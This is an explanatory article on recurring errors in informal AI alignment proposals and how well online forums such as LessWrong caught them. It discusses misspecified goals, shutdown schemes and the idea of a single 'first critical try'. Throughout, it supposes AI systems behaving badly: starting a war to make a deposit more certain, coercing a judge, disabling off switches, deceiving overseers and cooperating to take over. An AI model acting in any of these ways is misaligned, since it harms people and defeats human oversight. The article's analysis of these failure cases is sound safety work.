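# Recurring errors in informal AI alignment proposals, and how well online forums caught them

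## What is an informal alignment proposal, and how does a forum criticise one?

An informal alignment proposal is a scheme for making artificial intelligence (AI) safe that someone posts publicly without formal peer review. The authors are usually amateurs or early-career researchers. Since about 2000 they have posted these schemes on mailing lists, a group blog and three connected web forums: LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the EA (effective altruism) Forum. A critic is anyone who publicly points out a flaw, whether a commenter, a contest judge or a moderator. Critics usually give a counterexample, which is a situation where people follow the proposal exactly and still get a bad result.

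The alignment problem is how to get a powerful AI system to pursue what people actually want from it. Designers have to express what they want, perhaps as a formula or a set of examples, and whatever they write down leaves things out. These gaps rarely matter when the system is weak, but a strong system can search through many more courses of action than its designers considered, and it may choose one that follows their instructions exactly but wrecks something they forgot to mention. Writers in the 2000s called a system that avoids this "Friendly AI".

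Some vocabulary comes up in nearly every thread:

- A *utility function* is a rule that scores outcomes. An idealised agent takes the action with the highest expected score: for each possible outcome it multiplies the score by the probability that the action leads there, then adds up the products. In symbols, it picks the action *a* that maximises Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*). Example: a function that counts paperclips scores a world with a million paperclips at one million.
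- *Training* is the process that shapes a learning system, in which software runs the system on many cases and adjusts its internal numbers to improve its results. Example: a spam filter improves by sorting thousands of emails that people have already labelled.
- *Reward* is a number that a learning system receives during training, and it strengthens the behaviour that came before it. Example: a chess program gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the moves that preceded wins become more likely.
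- A *superintelligence* is an AI far better than the best human experts at almost every intellectual task. Example: a system that could out-design any team of vaccine researchers and also out-negotiate the diplomats arguing over the price.

### Where people posted

The first venues were mailing lists. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a participant's memoir, begins with "extropians", a list of the late 1990s where people talked about nanotechnology and having their bodies frozen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote there about AI, started a second list for the most startling subjects and named it SL4, for "Shock Level Four". The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates SL4's first email to February 6, 2000. Subscribers wrote to the whole list and a moderator kept order, but there was no voting. In a 2002 announcement, *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky wrote that advanced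 topics were preferred to "rehashing the basics".

Criticism on a mailing list could be as long as an essay. *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003), sent to SL4 and a second list, made four numbered objections to the guidelines of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Yudkowsky worked. One was that the guidelines relied on words such as "good", "valid" and "mistaken" without a rigorous standard for them, so a rich organisation building an AI could define them to suit itself. The institute replied and Hibbard answered. Because he had argued for government regulation, the institute also asked him to draft an enforceable rule, which he did.

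Overcoming Bias, which opened in November 2006, was a group blog about errors of human judgement. Most contributors could only submit drafts, which were published once a member of the editorial board approved them. Anyone could comment, though commenters are asked on its *About* page to keep each comment under 500 words. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote most of the posts.

LessWrong began in February 2009 with Yudkowsky's posts as its initial content, and some SL4 subscribers followed him there, according to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*. The site ran on Reddit-style software, so ordinary members could write posts as well as comments, and vote on both. LessWrong tells new users to vote up what they want to see more of and vote down what they want to see less of. The resulting score, called karma, affects what the site promotes and hides, and members with a good record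 cast heavier votes. Readers can now also vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, so they can upvote an objection they think is wrong. Moderators check each newcomer's first contribution and hold those who write about AI to a higher standard. Activity had declined by late 2017, when, according to the EA Forum, a full-time team relaunched the site on new code.

The AI Alignment Forum is narrower. According to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry, it opened on October 29, 2018, replacing an Agent Foundations Forum that dated from about 2015. AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, revised in August 2021, put the membership at 50 to 100 people, who could post and comment directly and promote other people's work. Everyone else could post on LessWrong and wait for a member to promote the piece, or submit it to a review queue. Each Alignment Forum post also appears on LessWrong, where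 non-members can reply, but the two sites keep separate karma. In its first three years the forum gathered roughly 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or four to five comments per post.

The EA Forum serves the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, and AI safety is one of its many subjects. Users don't need karma to post, comment or vote, but a moderator looks at each newcomer's first contribution. Newer posts and posts with more karma appear higher on the front page. Comments have the same separate agreement vote as on LessWrong, because the two sites ran on identical code until recently. Etherington (2026) reported in *EA Forum Update* that the forum now has less than one full-time engineer.

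### Who counts as an amateur

An amateur is someone who neither earns a living from AI safety research nor has formal training in it, and an early-career researcher is a student or someone in a first job in the field. Both labels are hard to apply. AI safety was hardly a profession when SL4 began, as its first email went out five months before the Singularity Institute was founded. Many posters have used pseudonyms, which hide any credentials they had. A non-member of the AI Alignment Forum may well be a paid researcher, because the forum sets its bar for membership above "working on AI Alignment professionally".

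The absence of peer review is a better test of whether a proposal is informal than the author's job, because it is easier to establish how a proposal was published than who wrote it. Professionals also post informally. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, for example, has profiles on both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and he advises the planned formal journal, with an editorial board, that *An Alignment Journal* announces. It has also recently become harder to tell whether a person wrote a post at all, and in July 2026 the EA Forum (2026) announced a trial of automatic labels for AI-written text.

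### One proposal, from posting to second objection

*The Friendly AI Game*, an early LessWrong thread with 178 comments, shows how proposal and criticism work on a small scale. The person who started it asked readers to reply with utility functions, stated as exactly as they could, and asked others to explain why a superhuman AI with that function would do something hideous.

A reader with the username Dorikka defended an entry that proposed giving the AI a utility function with an upper limit and having it shut down automatically when it reaches that limit. The AI would have an easy goal, such as depositing 100 US dollars in a certain bank account. The account must have no link to the AI's owner, or the AI might force the owner to deposit the money. The proposal is attractive because an AI that maximises dollars never has a reason to stop, whereas this one should soon finish and switch itself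 off.

Another reader, cousin_it, asked Dorikka to define "shut down". If the AI had built microscopic robots along the way, would they have to stop too, or would they be allowed to "continue eating the Earth"?

Dorikka repaired the scheme by redefining shutdown. The AI would make itself unable to act or calculate until someone outside restarted it, and any robots it controlled would also stop. To make sure it shut down, the designers could assign infinite utility to being shut down once the goal was complete.

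The second round of objections was to the repair. roystgnr pointed out that "shut down anything you have control over" sounds like the sort of event the designers were trying to avoid. This is a fair worry, since the AI might by then control a great deal. Dorikka proposed a narrower command, that the AI stop running code, writing code and sending signals. But this would again allow cousin_it's robots, if they could run without further signals. Dorikka also argued that the task was too easy for the AI to need exotic technology.

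Nick_Tarleton replied to this last point with an objection he credited to Carl Shulman. Suppose the AI has a 99.9 per cent chance of making the deposit by ordinary means, and could add another 0.099 percentage points by building nanotechnology, or by starting a nuclear war to distract anyone who could interfere. If success scores 1 and failure 0, the ordinary plan has an expected utility of 0.999 and the plan with the war 0.99999. The utility function has no penalty for the war, so the agent chooses it. Capping utility therefore does not limit the effort the agent will put into making success more certain.

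Dorikka answered that a quick series of attacks on several banks would work better than a war, and that the chance of the AI choosing war seemed tiny. Dorikka was disputing the example but not the reasoning, which applies to any drastic act that raises the probability at all. The answer also concedes that the supposedly safe AI might attack banks.

The scheme was only a few sentences long and had received three good objections, but neither roystgnr nor Nick_Tarleton mentioned a further defect in the repair. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity. Once a completed shutdown is worth infinite utility, a careful plan with a 99.9 per cent chance of reaching it has the same expected utility as a reckless plan with a 1 per cent chance, so the agent can no longer use the function to choose between them.

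A forum thread has no editor to rule on the outcome, so votes are the closest thing to a verdict. The objections from cousin_it and roystgnr each scored 8 and Nick_Tarleton's scored 6, while Dorikka's two repairs scored 1 each and the last defence scored 0. Some of the other replies were not meant as serious criticism. Johnicholas, for example, said he was writing science-fiction scenarios for amusement. Dorikka expected to lose and wanted to see "how far I can push this before my AI idea gets binned".

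### Two ways for the filter to fail

If forum criticism is a filter, it can fail by stopping something good or by passing something bad.

| | The proposal is sound, or contains a useful idea | The proposal has a real flaw |
|---|---|---|
| **Critics or moderators dismiss it** | Wrong rejection | Correct rejection |
| **Critics find nothing against it** | Correct acceptance | Missed flaw |

A wrong rejection occurs when critics or moderators dismiss a sound or useful idea. A missed flaw is an error that critics did not identify publicly, or identified only later, such as the infinity in Dorikka's repair.

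The share of correct verdicts is a poor measure of such a filter. If only 10 of 1,000 proposals were sound, a forum that rejected all 1,000 would be right 99 per cent of the time but would lose every good idea. Accepting fewer unsound proposals also tends to mean rejecting more sound ones, and vice versa, so the people who run a forum have to choose which error to guard against more. The AI Alignment Forum openly aims to show researchers only material that they will want to read, "even at the expense of some false negatives". Those false negatives do less harm than they might seem to, because a piece that the Alignment Forum turns down stays up on LessWrong.

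One good counterexample refutes a proposal as stated, but a failure to find one may only mean that nobody looked hard. *The Friendly AI Game* included a disclaimer that even if a utility function survived every attack in the thread, this would not prove it safe, and nobody should build an AI with it.

### What evidence there is

Four kinds of record survive. Threads are the best, since they preserve the proposal, the objection and the reply in the participants' own words. Critics have also listed the mistakes they kept seeing. Yudkowsky's *Fake Utility Functions*, for example, describes "several major classes of fast wrong solutions" that he had observed, though such a list reflects what one critic happened to see and remember. Contest organisers have published reports on the entries they judged. LessWrong's moderators also leave public comments on rejected posts explaining their reasons.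 In *A letter to the Editor*, a new member describes reading these comments to learn the rules, and being surprised at how many rejections were for text that a chatbot had written or seemed to have written.

All four over-represent proposals that somebody noticed. *We Need a Consolidated List of Bad AI Alignment Solutions* opens by claiming that many people have new ideas about alignment, assume someone has already refuted them, and never share them. This is one person's impression with no count behind it, but ideas that are never shared cannot be counted. The same thread suggests one reason people keep quiet. Its author, a self-described amateur, proposed that an AI treat humans as it would want a more powerful agent to treat it. One commenter advised people with proposals to spend at least five minutes on why they might not work. The author took this as an insult, and the commenter said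 that none was intended.

Proposals that were posted but got no replies are nearly as hard to learn from. We can't tell from an empty comment section whether readers thought the flaw too obvious to mention, gave up halfway through a long post, or never saw the post.

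## Which errors appear again and again in the critics' own lists?

Some critics who read many proposals have listed the mistakes they kept seeing. Five of these lists are detailed enough to compare, though the critics wrote them for different purposes.

The oldest of the critics' lists is Yudkowsky's *Fake Utility Functions*, from 2007. It describes one kind of wrong solution, a utility function that is far too simple, and adds that people who invent such functions don't look for objections to them. In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who was training about a dozen newcomers that summer, wrote about the ideas people tend to start with. *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* (Akash, 2022), written with Thomas Larsen, covers work habits, such as spending years on mathematics before attempting the problem. Akash, who also posts as Orpheus16, recommended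 it in *Leveling Up* (Orpheus16, 2023) to researchers with up to about two years' experience.

By 2023, LessWrong's traffic had doubled in a year, and its moderators were reading many newcomers' posts a day. One moderator, Raemon, posted a draft list of common failures in the thread *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* so that he could refer people to it later. The fifth list, *Aren't there easy solutions to AI alignment?*, is an answer on AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site for the public. It lists eight popular ideas that begin "Why can't we just", then five general ways such ideas fail.

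In the table, "yes" means that a list includes the error or a scheme that commits it, and "partly" means that it includes a related complaint or piece of advice. The table covers only entries about a proposal's content or how its author tested it, so it leaves out most of the seven traps.

| Error | *Fake Utility Functions* | Wentworth | Akash and Larsen | Raemon | AISafety.info |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
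| States the goal in one sentence or formula | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves the AI to work out what people want | – | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Uses one AI to align or control another | – | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Needs several tries | – | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Solves one part and leaves the core | – | – | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Works only while the AI is weak | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Expects behaviour to carry over to new conditions | – | – | – | – | Yes |
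| Makes the AI too harmless to help | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Trains the AI on human feedback | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Author doesn't look for objections | Yes | Partly | Partly | – | – |
| Author accepts senior researchers' framing | – | – | Yes | – | – |

### How much the agreement is worth

Only one error appears in three lists, and three more appear in two lists each. The other seven each appear in one list, although two of them also have partial matches in other lists.

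Even this modest agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the critics read one another's work, and two who object to the same thing may be repeating one observation. LessWrong's moderators expected newcomers to have absorbed the principles in Yudkowsky's early posts. The reading recommended to newcomers in Raemon's thread also included MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect alignment to fail, a reply by the researcher Paul Christiano, and the answers collected by Stampy, a project that became AISafety.info. (MIRI is the later name of the Singularity Institute.) Wentworth and Akash both recommended the alignment game tree, an exercise in which a group proposes solutions, breaks them and patches them.

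None of the critics counted how often each error occurred, so the table can't show which is the most common. Wentworth guessed that 75 per cent of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some way of using AI to align AI, but he described his impressions as highly subjective. A proper count would need a few hundred randomly chosen first proposals, sorted independently by at least two readers.

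A gap in the table is weak evidence that an error was rare, because neither Raemon's list nor Akash and Larsen's was meant to cover every technical flaw. Raemon wrote down what was filling his queue, and half of his draft is about posts arguing that alignment is hopeless or that AI risk is silly. Akash and Larsen were advising people who had already started doing research.

AISafety.info also describes its eight ideas as "flawed, incomplete, or hard to implement", which are very different verdicts. An idea that is hard to implement may still be right, and an incomplete one may only need additions.

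### Solving one part and leaving the core

People make this error when they address an easier part of the alignment problem and present their proposal as a solution to the whole. The amateur who started *We Need a Consolidated List of Bad AI Alignment Solutions* wanted an AI to follow a version of the Golden Rule. One commenter replied that this left out "value loading", the problem of giving a system the value its designers chose.

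The Golden Rule is an answer to what the AI should care about, but the author did not explain how to write code or choose a training method that would make the AI care about it. Anyone who could reliably install the Golden Rule in a superintelligence could probably install many other rules too, so most of the difficulty lies in this missing step.

Raemon also complained that newcomers suggest an AI should do something that sounds helpful in English, without describing how to make sure it does even approximately that. One of his reasons was that nobody knew how to point an AI at doing anything at all. He noted, however, that another researcher, Mark Xu, seemed to disagree with one of Raemon's colleagues on a related point. As Raemon understood him, Xu accepted that nobody could yet get an AI to do moderately complicated things, but expected the existing approach to training to make this possible.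 Raemon therefore didn't consider the question settled, though he still thought the typical newcomer making such a proposal was adding nothing new.

Events have supported Xu, since people now routinely give chatbots long instructions in English and get roughly what they asked for. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher David Dalrymple considers current models more aligned than he expected, but it also argues that the hardest problem remains untouched. Raemon's objection is still a good one if it is about reliability, because a chatbot usually following an instruction doesn't yet mean that people could trust a superintelligence to have it as a goal.

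Researchers can make the error too. Akash and Larsen warned that newcomers often join a senior researcher's project without understanding how it would help solve alignment as a whole. They then don't know what a solution has to achieve and can't tell whether their own part matters. The suggested remedy was to attempt the whole problem, even though they would probably fail.

A partial solution is fine if its author says which part it solves. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) points out that every alignment technique, including those professionals use, can fail in some conditions. Safety researchers have therefore increasingly turned to "defence in depth", using several protections in the hope that some hold when others fail.

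How much combining safeguards helps depends on whether they fail together. If two safeguards each fail in 10 per cent of dangerous situations and their failures are independent, both fail in 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1). If they always fail in the same situations, both still fail in 10 per cent, so the second adds nothing. An amateur's idea could therefore be valuable even if it fails often, as long as it works in some of the cases where existing safeguards don't.

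### Expecting behaviour to carry over to new conditions

Some proposals keep an AI safe only while its circumstances resemble the cases covered in its training, a range researchers call the training distribution.

Suppose engineers train a warehouse robot to handle fragile parcels gently, and every fragile parcel in the training warehouse has a red label. The robot could score perfectly by being gentle with either fragile parcels or parcels with red labels. The engineers can't tell from its training which rule it learned. If it learned to look for red labels, it will start breaking parcels in a warehouse where the fragile ones have blue labels. No number of further tests in the first warehouse would have revealed the problem.

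One condition that changes with advanced AI is how capable it is. A weak AI that behaves well may have learned to do what its overseers want, or whatever looks good to them. It behaves the same way in both cases until it can hide things.

*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* compares this problem to studying human medicine by experimenting only on lab mice. It argued that the AIs of the time were not advanced enough to show behaviour such as deceiving and manipulating people. That part of the argument is now out of date, because researchers have caught language models deceiving people in tests. The essay also compares making advanced AI safe to planning for first contact with aliens. Even if AIs with human-like abilities prove safe, nobody can be confident that the same methods will keep working on AIs far more capable than humans, because nobody has experience of anything that capable.

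Careful engineers also miss conditions that matter. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) gives the example of Mars Observer, an $813 million space probe that went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked through a valve, collected in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA could test a probe in a vacuum chamber, but it could not reproduce eleven months of weightlessness on Earth.

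This objection is easy to overuse. People rely on behaviour carrying over whenever they run a spam filter on new email, and it usually does. The weakness isn't limited to amateurs' proposals either. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* argues that the problem isn't specific to any one plan, because nobody can experiment directly on a superintelligent AI before one exists. A critic who says only that a scheme "might not generalise" could say the same about every rival scheme. The warehouse robot example is more useful because it specifies what changes (the colour of the labels) and why that makes the robot fail.

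### Needing several tries

Most engineers get things right by trying something, watching it fail and fixing it. AISafety.info includes trial and error in its list of flawed ideas because people will probably get only one try at aligning a superintelligence.

The chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts. If a method has a 30 per cent chance of working on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. But people can make all ten attempts only if they survive the failures.

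In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote of "the first critical try". *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) examines what this could mean, focusing on the first moment when an AI could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. Until then, people are safe because the AI is unable to take over, but afterwards they are safe only if it chooses not to. If they have misjudged its motives, they may not get the chance to correct the mistake.

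Carlsmith doubts that a single AI has to reach this position. He thinks people should try to prevent it by keeping the rest of the world powerful enough to resist any one system. Groups of AIs are a harder case, because people may be able to restrain one powerful AI only by relying on others, and all of them could then cooperate against people.

Some proposals try to avoid the problem by giving people a way to correct the AI after they release it. Yudkowsky answers with the example of Viking 1, a Mars lander built to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a repair. An off switch or a plan for retraining has the same weakness, because an early error or the AI itself might disable it.

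The main dispute is over how much people can learn before the critical try. In the comments on *Irretrievability*, a reader collected some earlier objections. Christiano had accused Yudkowsky of blurring two claims, that people must succeed on the first critical try and that they can't learn anything from experiments before it. Sam Marks, another researcher, had pointed out that AIs may start deceiving people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to practise. One of Yudkowsky's defenders replied that Yudkowsky had always been asking whether people would learn *enough*, so showing that they would learn something didn't answer him. Another commenter said the disagreement must then be about how much of what people learn from weaker AIs will apply to stronger ones. Stories about space probes can't settle that question, and nobody in the discussion offered a measurement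 that could.

Some professionals are counting on more than one try. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes a strategy for early artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. Its top priority is building tests and safeguards that would let developers notice a misaligned model and correct course, much as bumpers keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. An amateur's proposal shouldn't count as an error just because it relies on trial and error, but it should give a reason to think that people could still intervene after a failure.

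### Making an AI too harmless to help

Some proposals make an AI safe by removing nearly everything it could do. Raemon called the result "a very expensive rock" and asked how it improves on building nothing. Such a scheme may work perfectly, but other people will go on building AIs that do things. If one of ten companies developing dangerous AI switches to a harmless one, nine dangerous projects remain, and the company's customers will probably go to them.

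Dorikka's entry in *The Friendly AI Game* had this defect as well as the ones that readers found. Even if the plan had worked, the AI would have made only one small bank deposit and then switched itself off.

A commenter in *We Need a Consolidated List of Bad AI Alignment Solutions* made a similar objection to keeping an AI in a "box", where it can affect the world only by talking to a human. The commenter wrote that removing the AI's capabilities is a bad plan because the point is to create a useful AI. The commenter also said that the AI should be able to stop anyone from creating a dangerous one. This demand is much more questionable, because an AI that could block every other project might well have the kind of power that Carlsmith wants no single system to have.

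There are many possibilities between that and a rock. Carlsmith suggests, for example, that AIs that don't act as agents could help restrain those that do, perhaps through cybersecurity or oversight. Raemon's objection also assumes that other developers will carry on as before. A restriction that achieves almost nothing when one company adopts it could achieve a great deal if a law imposed it on all of them, but the proposal would then depend on getting that law passed and enforced.

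## Why do goals stated in one sentence or formula fail?

Stating an AI's whole goal in one sentence or formula is the error that appears in the most critics' lists. People do this with ordinary machines too. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies how humans and robots interact, told Quanta Magazine (2020) that people in the street would say "collision avoidance" if you asked them what a self-driving car should do. But cars that put safety above everything else drive too slowly and brake so often that passengers feel sick. Passengers also want a comfortable journey, but they don't think to mention it.

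A car company can discover a flaw in its stated goal when a passenger feels sick. People who proposed goals for a superintelligence had no such system to test, so they had to rely on argument. Yudkowsky thought their arguments tended to go wrong in the same way.

### How the case for a simple goal goes wrong

Yudkowsky planned to publish *Fake Utility Functions* on November 1, 2007, but it didn't appear until December 6 because the groundwork took more than a month of other posts, as he explained in *Fake Fake Utility Functions*. He thought he might have contributed to the problem by calling an AI's main aim its "supergoal". He meant only that the AI's other goals derived from it, but some readers took the term as an invitation to find the one rule behind all of ethics.

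In his example, someone proposes that a superintelligence should maximise complexity. A critic asks what would happen to a mother's love for her children. The proposer answers that the parent-child relationship is very complicated, so an AI that values complexity would encourage mothers to love their children.

The proposer stopped searching too early. An AI that maximised complexity would keep looking for something more complex than a family. One standard measure of complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that can reproduce a thing. By that measure, random noise is about as complex as anything of its size can be, so an AI using it would score higher by turning the family into random noise.

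The proposer also has the justification backwards. The proposer defends complexity by saying that it leads to a mother's love, so love is what the proposer really values. Someone who valued only complexity would defend a mother's love by saying that it adds complexity, and would give it up for anything more complicated. Yudkowsky compares this to selling bananas, which is easier if you claim that bananas lead to better sex than if you claim that sex is good only when it leads to bananas.

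Readers can test any one-principle proposal by describing a world that scores very highly on the principle but has none of its pleasant side effects, and then asking the author whether that world is good.

Yudkowsky told his commenters to "attack your own answer, don't wait for me to do it". He warned that people who look for objections out of duty tend to find only the ones they can already answer. One commenter, Roko, replied that he saw no good way to work on the problem without proposing preliminary solutions. His remedy for getting stuck on one idea was to propose many radically different ones.

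People kept proposing simple goals after the essay was published. Commenters linked to it in 2012 under a post titled "Complexity based moral values", and in 2014 under a proposal to give a superintelligence the goal of "logical depth relative to human history". About 16 years after publication, another commenter wrote that venture capitalists in Silicon Valley now liked the idea of maximising the rate of entropy creation. These are only three cases, but two closely resemble the example that Yudkowsky had already argued against.

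### Why a short description leaves things out

Yudkowsky expects every simple goal to fail because people value many things that don't reduce to one another. For example, a mother doesn't derive her love for her daughter from a moral theory. He compares writing a simple utility function for human morality to compressing a large computer file down to 10 bits. Ten bits can distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 files, and almost any file you care about won't be among them. If human values take a long description, a one-line formula will fail to capture them for the same reason.

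He adds that leaving out a single value could be catastrophic. His example is an AI whose goals include everything people want for themselves except control over their own lives. Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" describes a world with such an AI.

The philosopher Toby Ord objected in the comments that Yudkowsky had shown only what people aim at. Most utilitarians agree that people aim at many things besides happiness, but they claim that happiness is what makes a life go well, whether or not the person seeks it. Ord gave the example of someone with a brain malfunction who sincerely tries to have fewer friends, less knowledge and less happiness, and whose life gets worse as they succeed. If Ord is right, the true account of what is good for people might fit in one sentence, however messy human motives are.

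Yudkowsky said he would still oppose rewiring his brain to enjoy an illusion of scientific discovery, and he saw no reason to listen to someone who told him that only happiness mattered.

This dispute matters less for AI than for ethics. Ord said he would have "strong reservations" about making happiness an AI's goal, because he was uncertain and a mistake would have serious consequences. Another commenter with utilitarian sympathies worried that even very small errors in judging utility could lead a true maximiser to do horrific things. So a designer could be wrong to give an AI a one-sentence goal even if a one-sentence theory of ethics is correct.

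### Two goods and a system that counts one

The harm from leaving something people value out of a goal grows with the system's power. Suppose people divide ten units of resources between two goods, A and B, and the true value of a split is A × B. The best split is 5 and 5, which is worth 25. A designer forgets about B and tells the system to maximise A. If the system starts from the best split and can move up to *k* units from B to A, it will move all *k*, and the true value becomes (5 + *k*)(5 − *k*) = 25 − *k*².

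| Units the system can move | Split (A/B) | Score the designer sees (A) | True value (A × B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5/5 | 5 | 25 |
| 1 | 6/4 | 6 | 24 |
| 2 | 7/3 | 7 | 21 |
| 3 | 8/2 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 9/1 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 10/0 | 10 | 0 |

The loss of true value grows with the square of the system's power. A system that can move one unit raises the score by 20 per cent and loses only 4 per cent of the true value, so its designer might well call it a success. A system that can move five units doubles the score but loses all of the true value. Tests on the weak system would give the designer very little warning of this.

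A simple goal can also do good. If people start with 2 units of A and 8 of B, worth 2 × 8 = 16, a system that moves three units from B to A raises the value to 5 × 5 = 25. A narrow target works well when something is in short supply and the system stops in time.

The arithmetic also assumes that A can't make up for a lack of B. If the true value were A + B, every split would be worth 10 and forgetting B would do no harm. Yudkowsky's warning about a single missing value therefore applies to values whose absence other values can't make up for. Control over one's own life is plausibly one, since more comfort doesn't seem to compensate for having none of it. He doesn't show that every human value is like this, and people could probably live with some omissions.

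A designer who remembers B can add a minimum. If the system must leave at least 2 units of B, it will settle on 8/2, worth 16, which is much better than nothing. But a minimum protects only the goods that somebody remembered, and the system may satisfy it in an unwelcome way. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, another of Yudkowsky's posts from 2007, imagines an "Outcome Pump", a machine that resets time until the future its user has described comes about. The machine avoids futures in which the user presses its regret button. In the story, the user reaches for the button, but a burning beam falls from the sky and kills him before he can press it, so this future scores very well.

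### What players proposed in *The Friendly AI Game*

In March 2011, LessWrong readers played *The Friendly AI Game*, in which they proposed goals for an AI and looked for ways those goals could fail. The game grew out of a London meet-up where someone suggested an AI that cares only about a small geographical area. Another attendee, Cipergoth, replied that such an AI would probably build factories everywhere else to improve that area.

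The thread has 27 top-level comments. Three repeat an earlier entry and three propose nothing, which leaves 21 distinct proposals, counting a comment that raises two goals as one. Twenty of the 21 drew an objection. The table below sorts those 20 by the first reply on the page that describes a way for the proposal to fail, so each proposal counts once.

| First objection | Proposals | Example of a proposal |
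|---|---|---|
| The AI pursues its goal and harms something the goal left out | 4 | Send a billion bitcoins to one account |
| The AI does nothing useful, or too little to matter | 4 | Make one cheesecake |
| A key term has no clear definition, or nobody knows how to build the thing | 4 | Keep the AI's influence inside one area |
| Some people seize control, or get their way at others' expense | 4 | Give every person an AI of their own |
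| The AI gets around a restriction or fools its judge | 3 | Hide safeguards in files the AI won't read |
| The AI's good behaviour won't survive self-improvement | 1 | Breed 500 AIs in a simulation and delete the worst |

Another reader might reasonably move two or three proposals to a different row. For example, the first objection to an AI that needs its designer's approval was that the simulated designer inside it would be miserable. The table lists this under harm that the goal left out.

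The organiser wanted critics to describe a superhuman AI doing something hideous because of its utility function, but only four of the first objections clearly do that. About half the entries were judges, restrictions or breeding programmes rather than utility functions, often meant as a way of finding the right goal later. Sorting entries by their first objection also hides some later ones. For example, readers of Dorikka's bank-deposit scheme asked for a definition of "shut down" before anyone brought up nuclear war.

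The one-line bitcoin entry told the AI to send 1,000,000,000 bitcoins to the Singularity Institute's account. FAWS replied that only 21 million bitcoins are ever supposed to exist, so the AI couldn't do this safely. Armok_GoB hadn't known there was a limit, and Larks suggested lowering the figure to a million. Manfred worried that an AI in a hurry would turn its surroundings into computers to produce the coins. wedrifid pointed out that new bitcoins appear at a fixed rate however many computers are working on them. The AI would therefore have to get rich some other way, which would probably be more dangerous. Changing the number didn't help, because the goal still didn't limit how the AI could get the money.

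The full cheesecake entry in *The Friendly AI Game* was much more careful. The AI would make one reasonably good cheesecake, as judged by a person, within about a day. It would keep costs down and avoid breaking property law, and it would gain nothing from extra cakes or from anything that happened after a year. One reader suggested that the AI might engineer a virus to make the judge like the cake, even if the virus later killed everyone. The proposer, moonbatmemehack, answered that a cheesecake takes no more than an hour to make, so making a decent one would be quicker and cheaper than engineering a virus.

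This is a good answer, and nobody in the thread replied to it. But the AI has a simpler option than a virus. It has a humanoid robot and can talk to the judge, so it could bake the cheapest cake possible and threaten the judge until he approves. The entry forbids only violations of property law, and threatening someone isn't one.

The organiser had worried about this kind of entry because people might answer each objection with another condition and conclude that a safe goal is just a long list of special cases. Yudkowsky had similarly predicted in 2007 that any substitute for people's actual values would need "an infinite number of patches".

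The only proposal without a reply was to count "Descended People Years", the years lived by descendants of people alive today. The AI would publish a searchable list of ways to increase this number and leave people to carry them out. The measure counts a miserable year as much as a happy one, so 20 billion descendants living 50 wretched years each would score a trillion, while 8 billion living 100 good years each would score only 800 billion. People could refuse the AI's worst suggestions, but they would have to find the better ones further down the list. Nobody pointed out that the measure ignores quality of life, which is exactly the type of flaw the players were looking for.

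### Naming a goal and instilling it

A billion bitcoins is the wrong goal, but other entries had a reasonable aim and, like the Golden Rule proposal, didn't explain how to build a system that pursues it. One player proposed copying a human mind, removing its selfishness, self-delusion and rationalisation, and then increasing its intelligence. jimrandomh answered that a mind has no separate modules for these traits, and that it doesn't run on "an intelligence-fluid which you can pour in to upgrade". He objected to the lack of a method for making an unselfish, clear-headed mind, not to the aim itself.

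AISafety.info's *Could we tell the AI to do what's morally right?* also distinguishes two difficulties. People disagree about what is right and may be unable to state it briefly. Separately, nobody knows how to make an AI pursue any particular goal safely and reliably.

A chess program is easier to train than a kind AI, because software can check from the board whether a player has won, and no existing program can reliably detect from a camera feed whether someone has been kind. An author who proposes a kind AI therefore has to say what to use instead, such as ratings from human judges, and give some reason to think the system will learn to be kind rather than to do whatever the judges rate highly.

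A short instruction isn't always a mistake. *Value is Complex and Fragile* (2012) criticizes a "cottage industry" of people who propose one simple principle for AI. But it says that if an AI already shared all your standards of judgement, you could simply ask it to do what you should wish for. The instruction can be short because the AI already has the missing information.

Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV) is also a short description of something complicated. Roughly, an AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. When a player of the game asked whether this could have hideous results, wedrifid replied that other people might want very different things than he did, and get them. DanArmak added that nobody could say whether a given future was a likely result of CEV, let alone calculate what CEV would recommend. CEV avoids replacing human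 values with a crude formula, but its supporters still had to explain how a machine would work out what CEV recommends and why the machine would act on it.

### Would an intelligent system know what people meant?

An obvious objection is that a superintelligence should be clever enough to understand what people mean. In the 2007 comments on *Fake Utility Functions*, one reader asked why an AI couldn't behave like an ordinary subordinate, who has only a rough idea of what the boss wants and asks when in doubt. Another reader argued that an AI needs only one final goal, to interpret instructions correctly. With that goal, it would look for ambiguities, ask questions and learn as much about human morality as each instruction required.

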